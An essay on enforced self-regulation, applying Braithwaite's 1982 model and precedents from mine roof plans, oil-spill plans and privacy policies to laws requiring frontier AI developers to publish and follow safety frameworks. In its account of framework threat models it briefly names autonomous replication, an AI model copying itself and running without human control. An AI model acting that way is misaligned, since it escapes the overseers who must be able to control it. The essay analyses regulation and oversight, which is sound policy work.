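# Enforced self-regulation of frontier AI: laws that make developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks

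## Braithwaite's model and the objection that AI developers set their own standard

Under enforced self-regulation, each firm writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the state punishes breaches. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) as a way to control corporate crime, with drug makers, coal mines and company accounts in mind. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence look much like it. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models write their own protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and answer to the state for following them.

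That protocol is a safety framework. The term is "frontier AI framework" in the two state laws and "Safety and Security Framework" in the EU Code. Developers published such documents voluntarily before any of these laws existed. The obvious objection is that a company that writes its own standard, and can rewrite it, will seldom fail to meet it. Whether the new laws fix this problem or only write it into statute depends on how much of Braithwaite's scheme they contain.

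### What a safety framework contains

By mid-2024 three companies had published detailed frameworks: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025 nine more developers had frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and METR (2025) checked whether the new frameworks had the same components.

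A framework starts from threat models, the specific ways an AI model could contribute to a disaster. METR found that the three companies covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and running without human control) and the automation of AI research. For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. It then runs evaluations, tests meant to draw out everything the model can do, at intervals during training and before and after deployment. When the results come near a threshold, the developer has to put safeguards in place. Some safeguards limit what the deployed model will do for users, and others protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone who steals them has the model. Finally, the developer weighs the test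 results against the thresholds and safeguards and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

Suppose a developer sets its biology threshold at "substantial help to a person with a basic science degree in making a known pathogen". It asks volunteers to plan the work, half of them with the model and half without, and those with the model do somewhat better. Unless an outside authority has a say, the developer's own staff decide whether "somewhat better" amounts to "substantial help", whether the volunteers tried hard enough for the result to mean anything, and whether the filter on biology questions is good enough.

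METR also recorded that the companies intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and that they might update their policies as they learned more about the risks. Both are sensible in a young field, but an intention to explore oversight commits the companies to little, and they could use updates to loosen their policies.

*From Principles to Rules*, a paper on how governments might regulate frontier AI, classes these policies as self-regulation, along with the voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, but that it could develop some of the mechanisms that formal regulation would later need.

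### The circularity objection

One reason to think it would not be enough is circularity. Spelled out, the objection runs:

1. A developer judges a model safe enough to release because the model meets the developer's safety framework.
2. The developer wrote that framework, including the thresholds and the safeguards.
3. The developer runs or commissions the evaluations and decides what the results mean.
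4. The developer can change the framework, even when a model is about to fail it.
5. So when a developer reports that it followed its framework, outsiders learn that its conduct matched a standard of its own choosing. They do not learn that the risk is acceptable.
6. A law that only obliges developers to follow their own frameworks leaves all of this in place. It punishes inconsistency, and it gives the self-chosen standard legal force.

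This is narrower than it may look. It doesn't show that any particular framework is lax: a developer could write a strict one, and its employees, its insurers or its reputation might push it to. It doesn't show that publication is useless either, since outsiders can lay twelve frameworks side by side and complain about the weakest. The argument only establishes that compliance is poor evidence of safety when nobody else had a hand in the standard. (There is a nastier possibility, which is that legal force makes frameworks worse. A promise that can bring a fine is a promise that company lawyers will want to trim.)

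The objection's last step also works only against a law that does no more than enforce what developers have written. If the law sets a minimum standard as well, or lets an outsider reject a draft or block an amendment, the developer no longer has sole control of the standard and the argument loses a premise. Braithwaite's model includes all three safeguards, at least in theory.

### Why firms should write the rules at all

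Braithwaite began by arguing that the state will never be able to afford enough inspectors, and that firms can inspect themselves more often and more closely. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, a self-regulatory body for American brokers, inspected 45 per cent of its members. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one person for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance.

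Company inspectors can also run checks that government inspectors can't. One quality manager suspected that if his laboratory staff found a drug sample at 80 per cent strength, they would assume the test was faulty and write down 100. So he occasionally slipped understrength samples into their work to see whether they would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

None of this shows that firms *will* police themselves. Braithwaite argues that a voluntary programme stops violations that cost the company money or cost it nothing, and even some that pay in the short term but weaken the staff's habits of compliance. The company commonly ignores advice that would cost more than that to follow. His proposal was meant to use the firm's knowledge while removing its freedom to ignore that knowledge.

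Braithwaite's evidence came largely from interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies. He also interviewed officials and made some site visits. A good part of the case for internal inspectors therefore rests on what companies told him about their own inspectors.

### The model, step by step

Under Braithwaite's model, the government first requires each company to write a set of rules suited to its own circumstances. A company might fail to write any, so Braithwaite suggested heavier penalties for having no rules than for breaking them.

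The company then submits its rules to a regulatory agency, which ratifies them or, if they are not stringent enough, sends them back for revision. Amendments seem to need the agency's consent as well. Braithwaite imagines a drug maker that wants to replace an old quality test with a better method. The agency permits the change at once, where an ordinary regulator would hesitate over setting a precedent. The company does not make the change alone and tell the agency afterwards.

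Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the draft before the agency decides. Braithwaite acknowledged that their participation can slow approval. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing to intervene.

The agency judges whether a draft is strict enough against minimum standards enacted by the legislature, and it may not ratify rules that fall below them. Such standards can easily become platitudes, so Braithwaite gave examples of ones that would not, mostly for coal mining. The legislature could tell the agency to reject any rules that promise no better safety than the existing statute, or to approve rules with the aim of halving deaths and injuries by a certain year. It could also base the standard on the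 safer firms' records. One coal company had 21 lost-workday injuries for every 200,000 hours worked in its underground mines, another had 3, and five of the twenty largest producers kept below 6. The agency could therefore insist on rules strict enough that fewer than 6 could reasonably be expected. For pollution, the legislature might define a level of ecological threat that no circumstances excuse.

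The company handles day-to-day enforcement through an internal compliance group, which it sets up and pays for. The group is independent of the managers whose work it checks, and it finds violations and recommends discipline. Management can overrule the group, but the group's director must then report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Braithwaite also suggested a quarterly declaration, signed by the director, that every violation the group found had been either corrected or reported to the government. He thought a company might also have to notify the agency, with reasons, whenever it dismissed a compliance director.

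In Braithwaite's model, government inspectors mostly audit the company's compliance group. They assess its independence, efficiency and toughness, check how many violators the company has disciplined, and still make some spot inspections of their own. They do not read the group's routine reports, because staff who expect the regulator to read every memo will write blander ones. Braithwaite proposed that the company keep these reports private as long as it follows the group's advice, and lose that privilege where it refuses. He admitted that this puts the government in an ethical dilemma, since some of those unread reports will describe violations of the law.

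Finally, a breach of the ratified rules is an offence, and prosecutors concentrate on companies that subvert their compliance groups. Firms too small to afford such a group stay under direct government inspection. No scheme in 1982 had all of these parts, but Braithwaite could point to existing examples of some, such as mine operators' safety plans and oil companies' spill plans.

### "True and fair" accounts

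Braithwaite applied the idea to corporate accounting. Most countries let prosecutors charge a company that fails to present "true and fair" accounts or to use "accepted accounting standards". But accountants disagree about what these phrases mean, so a company on trial can easily defend itself by finding an eminent accountant to testify that its practices are professionally acceptable.

If the legislature responded by writing detailed accounting rules, the same rules would have to suit a bank, a manufacturer, a holding company and a backyard business. Accounts designed for the state's purposes would also be less useful to the managers who need them to run the firm. Legislatures have therefore generally chosen vague standards, even though nobody can enforce them.

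Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own accounting rules, precise enough to fit its business and close enough to other companies' rules that investors can compare the results. The agency ratifies the rules, and investors can read them. Any departure from the ratified rules is by definition an unacceptable practice. The prosecutor no longer has to prove that the accounts were unfair in some general sense, only that the company broke its own rules, for example by valuing its unsold stock by a different method from the one they specify.

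A legislature that wants to prevent AI catastrophes faces much the same choice. A duty to "take reasonable care" invites experts to dispute what is reasonable, and a statute full of specific tests would probably be out of date within a year or two. A framework written by the developer and binding on it could avoid both problems, but only if its thresholds are definite. In Braithwaite's example, an agency insists that they are. Without such an agency, a company can write a phrase as vague as "true and fair" into its own rules, and a breach would again be hard for a prosecutor to prove.

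### The reasons for it

Braithwaite's first argument for enforced self-regulation is that it tailors rules to each firm. A universal rule is too strict for some firms and too lax for others, and it can force the best firm in an industry to install worse equipment than it would have chosen. He borrowed a formal version of this argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm complies with a standard only while compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught. Tightening the standard raises the cost of compliance but leaves the expected penalty roughly the same.

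Suppose two factories each face an expected penalty of $1 million for exceeding a pollution limit. The modern factory can meet a moderate limit for $400,000 and a strict one for $700,000, while the old factory would need $900,000 and $1.6 million. Both would comply with the moderate limit. If the government imposed the strict limit on both, the old factory would not comply, and total pollution may well rise. A strict limit for the modern factory and a moderate one for the old would result in less pollution than either uniform rule.

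This argument applies rather poorly to AI. Pollution adds up across factories, so a larger cut at one can offset a smaller cut at another. But if the AI developer with the loosest rules causes a catastrophe, its competitors' care doesn't offset the harm. Tailoring may still make sense for methods of testing and protection, where developers do differ, but it is a weak reason to let the tolerated level of risk depend on what each developer can afford.

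Braithwaite's argument about speed fits AI better. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, a universal rule can take years to draft while every affected industry objects. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the agency tells all companies at once to write stricter rules. It will have to haggle with the reluctant ones, but meanwhile the willing ones are already following their new rules. Under ordinary regulation, they would wait for the final text before spending anything. AI models and the methods for testing them change within months, so a developer could reasonably ask to amend its framework just as quickly. But critics who raise the circularity objection are complaining about exactly this kind of quick amendment. Quick amendment is compatible with meeting their objection only if someone outside the company has to agree to each change.

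Braithwaite also argued that writing the rules makes a company more committed to them. An Australian drug executive had told him that if the company fudged its research results, it was the Health Department's job to find out. A company has more trouble taking that attitude to its own rules, and organisational research had found that people accept decisions more readily, and carry them out better, when they helped make them. Braithwaite also inverted an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had observed that managers often can't get workers to wear helmets or masks until they can say that the government insists. A ratified company rule has the authority of both the company and the government. Braithwaite granted that commitment will be weaker where the agency vetoed the first draft. This leaves a tension in the model, because the harder an agency pushes during ratification, the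 less the rules feel like the company's own.

The last of Braithwaite's main reasons is that convictions would be easier to obtain. Precise wording gives the defence less to argue about. Short rules for one firm probably contain fewer loopholes than long rules for a whole economy. If management has overruled the compliance group, the director's report gives the prosecutor a document to put before the court and a good idea of whom to subpoena. Braithwaite had no conviction rates from a working scheme to test these predictions.

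### The weaknesses Braithwaite conceded

Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses of his own model. Some matter less for frontier AI than for industry at large. For example, he worried that agencies would have to approve thousands of rulebooks, but there are not thousands of frontier developers. Others are legal, notably the doubt about whether courts would accept privately written rules as law. Three directly concern the objection that AI developers set their own standard.

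Writing rules firm by firm might increase the risk of capture, in which the agency ends up serving the industry. A national campaign group will fight a lax nationwide limit on effluent but is less likely to contest one factory's permit. Braithwaite replied that local people sometimes will. Mine safety officials told him of cases in which protests by miners had forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a plan. Where cosy local deals would be intolerable, as with coal dust levels in mines, he wanted a national limit that no firm could negotiate, even if a mine that couldn't meet it went out of business.

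Braithwaite's answer to regulatory capture relies on public minimum standards and on people who live close to the hazard. It helps that there are few enough frontier developers for national groups to read every framework. But nobody is quite as close to the hazards of a developer's work as a miner is to those of a mine roof. The developer's own researchers may come closest, but criticizing their employer could put their jobs at risk.

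Braithwaite conceded the most on evasive drafting. Companies would slip in provisions whose implications the agency failed to notice, and their lawyers would spend more time on the text than any civil servant could. He wrote that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that business evades every system of control. He suspected that simple rules over which companies had a good deal of control would be no easier to evade than complex rules over which they had less, because complexity is what usually defeats prosecutors. He also doubted that companies had so little control over the existing rules. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association had boasted that, of some 60 proposed regulations on which it commented, at least a third never appeared in final form and every one took up a significant part of its suggestions. Braithwaite left the question open because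 the evidence to settle it did not yet exist.

The reply holds only if the company's rules are simple and specific. A company that expects to be prosecuted under its own rules has a strong incentive to make them complicated and vague. In the model, only the agency's power to send back a draft counters that incentive, so without ratification a company would have little reason to avoid evasive drafting.

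Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most that the compliance group would not be fully independent. It might put loyalty to the firm above the rules, or management might pressure it. His remedy was partly to change reporting lines. He proposed that compliance staff answer to a compliance superior who hires them and sets their bonuses, and that the head of compliance answer to the chief executive or a board committee, never to production or sales managers. In some American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality director's decision on a batch, and had to do so in writing. Braithwaite thought the best guarantee was the criminal penalty for failing to report, since a few prosecutions would teach directors to put the company at risk before themselves. He accepted that management could still make life miserable for the group, for example by refusing travel or assigning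 bad offices. His only reply was that he had seen tough compliance groups win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first.

One part of that defence depends heavily on conditions in the drug industry. Braithwaite argued that a company president would be foolish to overrule quality control, because losing one batch matters little to the president compared with being blamed for injured customers. A frontier developer's next flagship model can be most of what the company has to sell that year, with competitors close behind. This gives the chief executive more reason to overrule, though Braithwaite's argument relies on that person to resist the temptation. If anything, this makes the duty to report an overruling to someone outside the company more important for AI than it was for drugs.

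### What Ayres and Braithwaite added

Ten years later, Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres reworked the article as a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), where they placed the model in a pyramid of regulatory strategies. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base. If an industry abuses it, the state moves up to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally to regulation with automatic punishment. The visible threat of moving up a level is supposed to make the current one work. Sanctions against a single firm form a second pyramid, which rises from persuasion and warning letters through fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. They argued that a regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down will hardly ever dare to use it, and that companies know this.

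They also gave outsiders a larger role through what they called tripartism, in which public interest groups join the regulator and the firm as a third party. These groups could comment on the draft rules, see reports of overruling and, where feasible, sit on the internal compliance group. Tripartism was the main safeguard they proposed against regulatory capture. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that it underestimates how subtly and in how many ways interest groups exert influence, and that its recommendations are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better. That worry is fair for AI policy, where companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology.

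Another addition was a set of default rules, which the state writes and applies to any firm that has not secured approval for its own. If the defaults are deliberately strict, a firm that wants different rules has to justify them, and it no longer benefits from delay. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguished enforced self-regulation, in which the state negotiates with each firm, from coregulation, in which an industry association writes common rules under some government oversight.

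### A checklist

A law can have some of these elements and lack others. Whether it has a given element is fairly clear-cut, and most of the elements are relevant to a particular step of the circularity argument.

| Element | Question about a given law | Bearing on circularity |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to write rules | Must each developer write a framework specific enough to break? | None by itself; it creates the self-written standard |
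| Public floor | Is there a minimum level of safety below which no framework may fall? | Limits the developer's choice of standard |
| Ratification | Can an agency reject a framework, or an amendment, before it takes effect? | Ends the developer's sole control over writing and rewriting |
| Outside comment | Can third parties object before the framework binds? | Exposes weak or evasive drafting |
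| Internal compliance group | Does a unit independent of management check that the developer follows its framework? | Separates the judge of compliance from the managers who want the release |
| Duty to report overruling | Must someone tell the state when management rejects that unit's advice, on pain of personal liability? | Stops management from settling the question in private |
| Public audit | Does the state, or an auditor answerable to it, examine the unit and make its own checks? | Tests the developer's reading of its own results |
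| Punishment | Is breach of the framework an offence, with penalties large enough to matter? | Makes the standard binding, whatever its quality |
| Defaults and escalation (1992) | Do stricter rules apply if a developer writes none, or writes bad ones? | Makes a weak framework costly to the developer |

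## Mine plans, oil-spill plans and privacy policies as earlier cases of enforced private rules

American regulators have been punishing companies for breaking their own written rules since the 1970s. Coal mine operators write plans for supporting mine roofs, oil depot operators write plans for preventing spills, and website operators publish policies on what they do with personal data. The government can act against a company that breaches any of these documents, but its role in drawing them up varies a great deal. A mine operator may not use its plan until a federal agency approves it. An oil depot's plan is binding even if no official has ever read it. A privacy policy often begins as a voluntary promise, and the federal government steps in only when the promise turns out to be false.

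SB 53, California's AI law, has no approval step, so in this respect it is closer to the rules for oil depots and websites than to those for mines.

### Mine roofs

Braithwaite thought the 1977 mine safety law was perhaps the most developed example of a government enforcing privately written rules. When he wrote, roof falls were the leading cause of fatal accidents in American mines, and no single way of supporting a roof suits every coal seam. Mine operators submitted roof-control plans to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), whose regulations set standards for seven types of roof support. An operator could also use its own method if it convinced the agency's district manager that miners would be no less protected.

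The system still works in much the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Roof control plan-approval criteria* (2013), the district manager applies published criteria mine by mine and may demand extra measures. The manager may also approve a plan that departs from the criteria if it keeps the roof and walls under effective control. Under the text in force in January 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *Roof control plan*, an operator may not use a plan or a revision before it is approved and must make the plan available to the miners. The agency reviews each plan at least every six months.

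If a mine's plan puts roof bolts four feet apart and the operator wants to save money by spacing them at five, it has to write the change into the plan, show that the rock will bear it, and wait for approval. If a crew starts using the wider spacing before then, an inspector can prove the breach with a tape measure. The operator chose the original spacing but can't change it alone, which removes one premise of the circularity objection.

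Officials told Braithwaite that the agency was slow to approve plans when the system was new, but that by the early 1980s most roof, dust and ventilation plans took only a couple of person-days to review. About 90 per cent of the dust plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in. An innovative plan needed a long written explanation and could take up to thirty person-days. Companies consulted officials informally before submitting anything unusual. Under a related procedure, an operator can petition to replace a mandatory standard with a method that protects miners at least as well. The agency had granted about 600 such petitions since 1977, spending roughly three person-days on each.

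On these figures, ratification would be unlikely to overwhelm an AI regulator. At thirty person-days each, reviewing the twelve frameworks that existed by March 2025 would occupy fewer than two officials for a year. AI reviews would surely take longer, since mine officials have decades of roof falls to learn from and AI officials have nothing comparable. But even if each review took ten times as long, fewer than twenty officials could complete them all in a year.

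Mine plans take little work to approve partly because many contain little that the operator wrote. Virginia Energy, a state agency, supplies operators with a generic roof-control plan that already contains the usual undertakings, such as training new miners in roof hazards and explaining the plan to them before they start work. An operator who fills in such a form probably feels little pride of authorship, which weakens the argument that companies are more committed to rules they wrote. But it is also difficult to write evasive rules on a form that somebody else designed.

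Prosecutors have enforced mine plans, at least after deaths. By the spring of 1981 they had won several criminal convictions that turned partly on departures from approved roof plans. In one case, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company got sixty days in jail for failing to follow a plan that the Labor Department had approved. The offence caused a roof fall that killed one miner and injured another. As far as Braithwaite knew, no other executive had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules that the government had ratified. Penalties for breaking the terms of a granted petition were also rare. Officials attributed this to companies' commitment to rules they had requested themselves, but lax inspection could also explain it.

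Operators can challenge the agency over what a plan should contain. MSHA's *Roof Control and Ground Support Plan Review Procedures* (2020), a handbook for the agency's reviewers, states that each operator must develop and follow an approved plan that suits the mine's geology and mining system. C.W. Mining, a coal company, submitted a new plan under protest. It claimed that the agency had improperly revoked its old plan, had failed to negotiate in good faith, and had left it with a less safe one. FMSHRC (1996), the independent commission that reviews such disputes, upheld a citation against the company for operating without an approved plan. Earlier that year, one of the commission's judges had thrown out a citation against Somerset Mining under the same rule, according to FMSHRC records. The agency doesn't always win, but an operator can't lawfully mine under its own unapproved plan during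 a dispute.

Approval didn't guarantee a good plan. A coal mining official told Braithwaite that weak plans could explain the country's last four major mine disasters. If the agency had approved those plans, as its rules required, then it had missed their most important defects.

### Chrysler and the defence that no harm was done

In *United States v. Chrysler Corp.* (1979), a federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether the government could punish a company for breaking its own rule while still meeting the general legal standard behind it.

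Under the Clean Air Act, a car maker needs a certificate that its vehicles conform to the federal emission limits. As Braithwaite described the process, the maker applies with a list of the parts and settings that could reasonably affect emissions, and the certificate it receives after approval is in effect a licence to sell cars built to those specifications. When Chrysler departed from some of its listed specifications, the government sought civil penalties. Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but the court upheld the penalties. Braithwaite took the principle to be that a firm's particular rules bind it even when breaking them does not violate the general standard.

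If courts treated safety frameworks the same way, a developer that skipped a promised test could not defend itself by showing that the model was harmless. But the government had approved Chrysler's specifications and made them a condition of selling the cars, and a court might be less strict about a document that no official ever accepted.

The principle also gives company lawyers another reason to cut back any promise that goes beyond the law. A developer whose framework needs no approval can cut back further than Chrysler could, because Chrysler's application had to be detailed enough for the government to approve.

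### Oil-spill plans that took effect without approval

In one respect, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went beyond what Braithwaite proposed. Under the rules he described, any company that produced, distributed or stored oil had to follow EPA guidelines to prepare a plan for preventing and containing spills. A professional engineer certified that the plan accorded with good engineering practice. The EPA reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred, but a company that departed from its plan could face a civil penalty of $5,000 a day.

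The company chose and paid the engineer who certified its oil-spill plan, but the engineer still had some independence. The engineer had a state licence to lose and judged the plan against a professional standard that the company hadn't written. Engineers broadly agree on how thick a tank wall should be and how large a basin must be to catch a leak. Nobody licenses AI evaluators, and there is much less agreement on what counts as good evaluation, so a similar certificate for a safety framework would provide less assurance.

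A bigger problem is that an agency that reads a plan only after a spill learns about the plan's faults from the spill. This may be tolerable where most spills are small, because the agency can require changes before a large one happens, but it is a poor way to deal with a disaster that may happen without smaller ones first.

The basic design survives, though the government has since tightened it for dangerous sites. A facility generally needs a prevention plan if it can store more than 1,320 gallons of oil above ground. Most facilities still need an engineer to certify the plan, but small ones with a clean record may certify their own. The facility keeps the plan on site, where EPA inspectors can examine it. It must send the agency information after a spill of more than 1,000 gallons, or after two spills of more than 42 gallons each within a year, and the EPA can then order amendments. Congress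 raised the maximum penalty in 1990, and after adjustments for inflation, it now exceeds $50,000 a day.

The same 1990 law, passed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, added a separate duty for facilities whose spills could do substantial harm. They must send the EPA a plan for responding to a large spill, and the agency must approve the plans of the most dangerous facilities. Congress left small depots under a system in which plans need no approval.

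### BP's approved plan and its walruses

Government approval proved to be of very little value in the Gulf of Mexico. Offshore operators also had to have oil-spill response plans, which the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service approved. It approved BP's plan for the Gulf in 2009. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people, and BP's well leaked for almost three months.

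That June, the Associated Press reported that BP's plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live there, and named as an expert adviser a scientist who had died in 2005. At a hearing a few days later, House members pointed out that four other oil companies, which had used the same consultancy as BP, had nearly identical plans, and that three of these also mentioned walruses.

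Someone had evidently copied the reference to walruses from text written for Arctic waters, and neither BP nor the regulator had noticed, so it is unlikely that either had read the rest of the plan carefully. According to the plan, BP could recover almost 500,000 barrels of spilled oil a day. The government later estimated that the well had leaked at most about 62,000 barrels a day and that skimming vessels had collected only about 3 per cent of the total. A reviewer who had asked BP to demonstrate its equipment in realistic conditions might have discovered this shortfall before the accident.

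A similar failure had already occurred in aviation. An airline writes the procedures for each new route, including flight paths and minimum altitudes, and the national aviation authority ratifies them. Braithwaite expected officials to approve a standard route such as New York to London with little review, and hoped they would examine an unusual one very closely. He partly blamed the lack of such close scrutiny for the crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight, with 257 people aboard, on Mount Erebus in Antarctica.

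Government approval of a plan is only as good as the review behind it, and a careless approval can be worse than none if it lets the company claim that the government has checked its plan. This matters for AI because every new frontier model is in some ways unusual, but a regulator could easily come to treat safety frameworks as routine if companies start borrowing each other's wording, as the oil companies did.

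### Privacy policies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead enforces privacy policies through a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A privacy policy is a statement to consumers, so it is deceptive if a company promises not to sell its users' data and then sells it. The FTC doesn't need to have approved the policy or to show that the sale was otherwise illegal. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against the web-hosting company GeoCities, which had allegedly passed on personal information after telling members it would not do so without permission.

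The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it usually settles, and the company accepts an order lasting twenty years. A company that breaks the order can then be fined. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order it had accepted in 2012.

These orders can contain a good deal of Braithwaite's model. He pointed to earlier FTC cases in which companies that had misled consumers had to adopt new policies, set up internal monitoring and keep records that the commission could check. Facebook's 2019 settlement went further. It created a privacy committee of independent directors and required the chief executive to certify compliance every quarter, with personal liability for a false certificate. This is close to the quarterly declaration that Braithwaite suggested for compliance directors in 1982, but the requirement was imposed on Facebook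 only after it had been caught twice.

The commission has also limited how companies can change their privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children. Gateway had promised not to share customers' details, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to details it had collected under the old one. The commission treated this as unfair. A company may therefore change its promise to future customers but can't freely withdraw the one it made to existing customers. This principle would be hard to use against a developer that loosens its safety framework. Gateway's customers had handed over their data relying on a particular version of the policy, whereas a framework is a promise to the public about models that may not exist yet.

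California has gone further than federal law since 2004 by requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a privacy policy. An operator breaks the law if it violates its own policy either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially. The policy must cover certain topics, but its text doesn't need state approval. Of the precedents here, this law is probably the closest in form to SB 53, which the same legislature passed two decades later.

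Enforcement gave companies a strong reason to write vaguer policies, because a website that says it "may share information with trusted partners" is much harder to catch breaking its word than one that promises never to share email addresses. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), Ryan Amos and colleagues at Princeton collected more than a million archived policies spanning over twenty years. In that time the policies doubled in length and the median policy became a full school grade harder to read. Many policies also failed to disclose common tracking technologies.

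That fits the prediction but doesn't prove it. A long policy can be precise, and policies also grew because websites began doing more with data and because European law required more disclosure. Nobody knows what companies would have written without FTC enforcement. Still, it is hard to claim that the threat of enforcement made privacy policies clear. The FTC's best protection against vague wording has been its power to call a practice unfair whatever the policy says, which works as a rough public minimum standard.

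### What researchers have measured

Researchers usually study these schemes as "management-based regulation", in which the state requires a firm to plan how it will control a risk but does not prescribe the equipment or the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, noted how much this resembled enforced self-regulation. They also found that regulators in fields such as food safety and mining seemed to have arrived at the idea independently, with little comparative analysis of how well it worked.

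The best evidence in its favour comes from laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require factories to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data over time on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under these laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less of a pollutant.

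The comparison is much better than a before-and-after one, because releases were changing in all states. But states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways.

It is also easy to read too much into this result, since the laws didn't necessarily enforce the plans. Massachusetts is an example. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, a review of that state's law, describes a demanding planning process: factories report their chemical use every year, pay a fee, and write a plan every two years, which a planner trained and certified by the state must certify. <!-- -->

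According to that assessment, published in 2010, amendments adopted in 2006 also made the planning rules more flexible. The factory has no legal duty to carry out its plan, so Bennear's result is mostly evidence that managers who are made to look for reductions find some. Many of those reductions probably saved money on chemicals and waste. The result is weaker evidence about measures that a company would rather not take, such as delaying the release of a profitable AI model.

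Other studies of pollution prevention estimate the size of the effect. *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) compared changes at facilities with and without source-reduction projects, and found that an average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year. The overall effect of state programmes seems to be much smaller. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that releases fell by only about 1 to 1.5 per cent where a programme came with matching funds, and that fees and penalties worked only for chemicals that were easy to monitor. Both estimates could be right, since a programme can encourage projects without producing many.

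All this research relies on what factories report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and design of state programmes, and found that such mechanisms can affect pollution. It also found that better monitoring could raise or lower *reported* releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A factory that expects no checks can report a reduction it never made, and when checks improve, its figures may rise even though its pollution hasn't. A fall in the number of dangerous results that AI developers report would be ambiguous in the same way.

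Small food businesses did much worse than factories. British regulations of 1995 required each food business to identify the steps critical to food safety and set up its own procedures for controlling them, a process called hazard analysis. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied catering businesses in England and Wales. For each business, they examined the inspection history, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves, so they didn't have to rely on the owner's account.

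About 42 per cent of the owners did not understand what hazard analysis meant or required, and a quarter of the businesses had never heard of it. Of the rest, a third had written something down, and only half of those, or about one in eight of all the businesses, had ever reviewed what they wrote. Those with plans had needed help from a consultant or a local inspector, and the inspectors often gave them a checklist of what to include. The owners then regarded the plan as the inspector's responsibility, the attitude that self-written rules were supposed to change.

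Inconsistent enforcement made this worse. One baker recalled an inspector who wanted flyscreens on all the windows, but nobody mentioned them at the next inspection, when the bakery still had none. Three-quarters of the businesses felt a legal duty to comply, but only 9 per cent felt a moral one. LSE's *Informing food hygiene regulation and compliance to prevent food-borne disease and death* describes research that also challenged the assumption that businesses, especially small ones, can regulate themselves. The research became the basis for four recommendations after a government inquiry into an *E. coli* outbreak in 2005.

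Unlike small cafés, frontier developers employ specialists and understand the hazards of their models at least as well as any regulator does. The food studies are a reason for caution about extending such laws to small companies, which Braithwaite had already proposed keeping under direct inspection. They give much less reason to doubt that a large AI developer could write a competent framework. The oil companies are a better comparison for whether it would want to, since they had plenty of expertise and still submitted a spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which don't live there.

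### The conditions for success

Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based regulation makes the most sense when firms differ widely and the government can't easily measure results. If firms were alike, the government could write one rule for all of them, and if results were easy to measure, it could set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, especially the second, because no one can directly observe how close a model has come to causing a catastrophe.

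The studies found the clearest benefits where regulators could measure something. Fees and penalties worked for chemicals that were easy to monitor, and roof plans are enforceable because an inspector can see whether a support is missing. With AI, the state turns to firms' own rules because it can't measure the risk, which also makes it hard to tell whether those rules work. The best response is probably to make frameworks specify actions that an outsider can check, such as running a named test before release or keeping model weights on certain systems. But a company may take every listed action and still have an unsafe model, so someone with the power to reject the list has to judge whether it is adequate.

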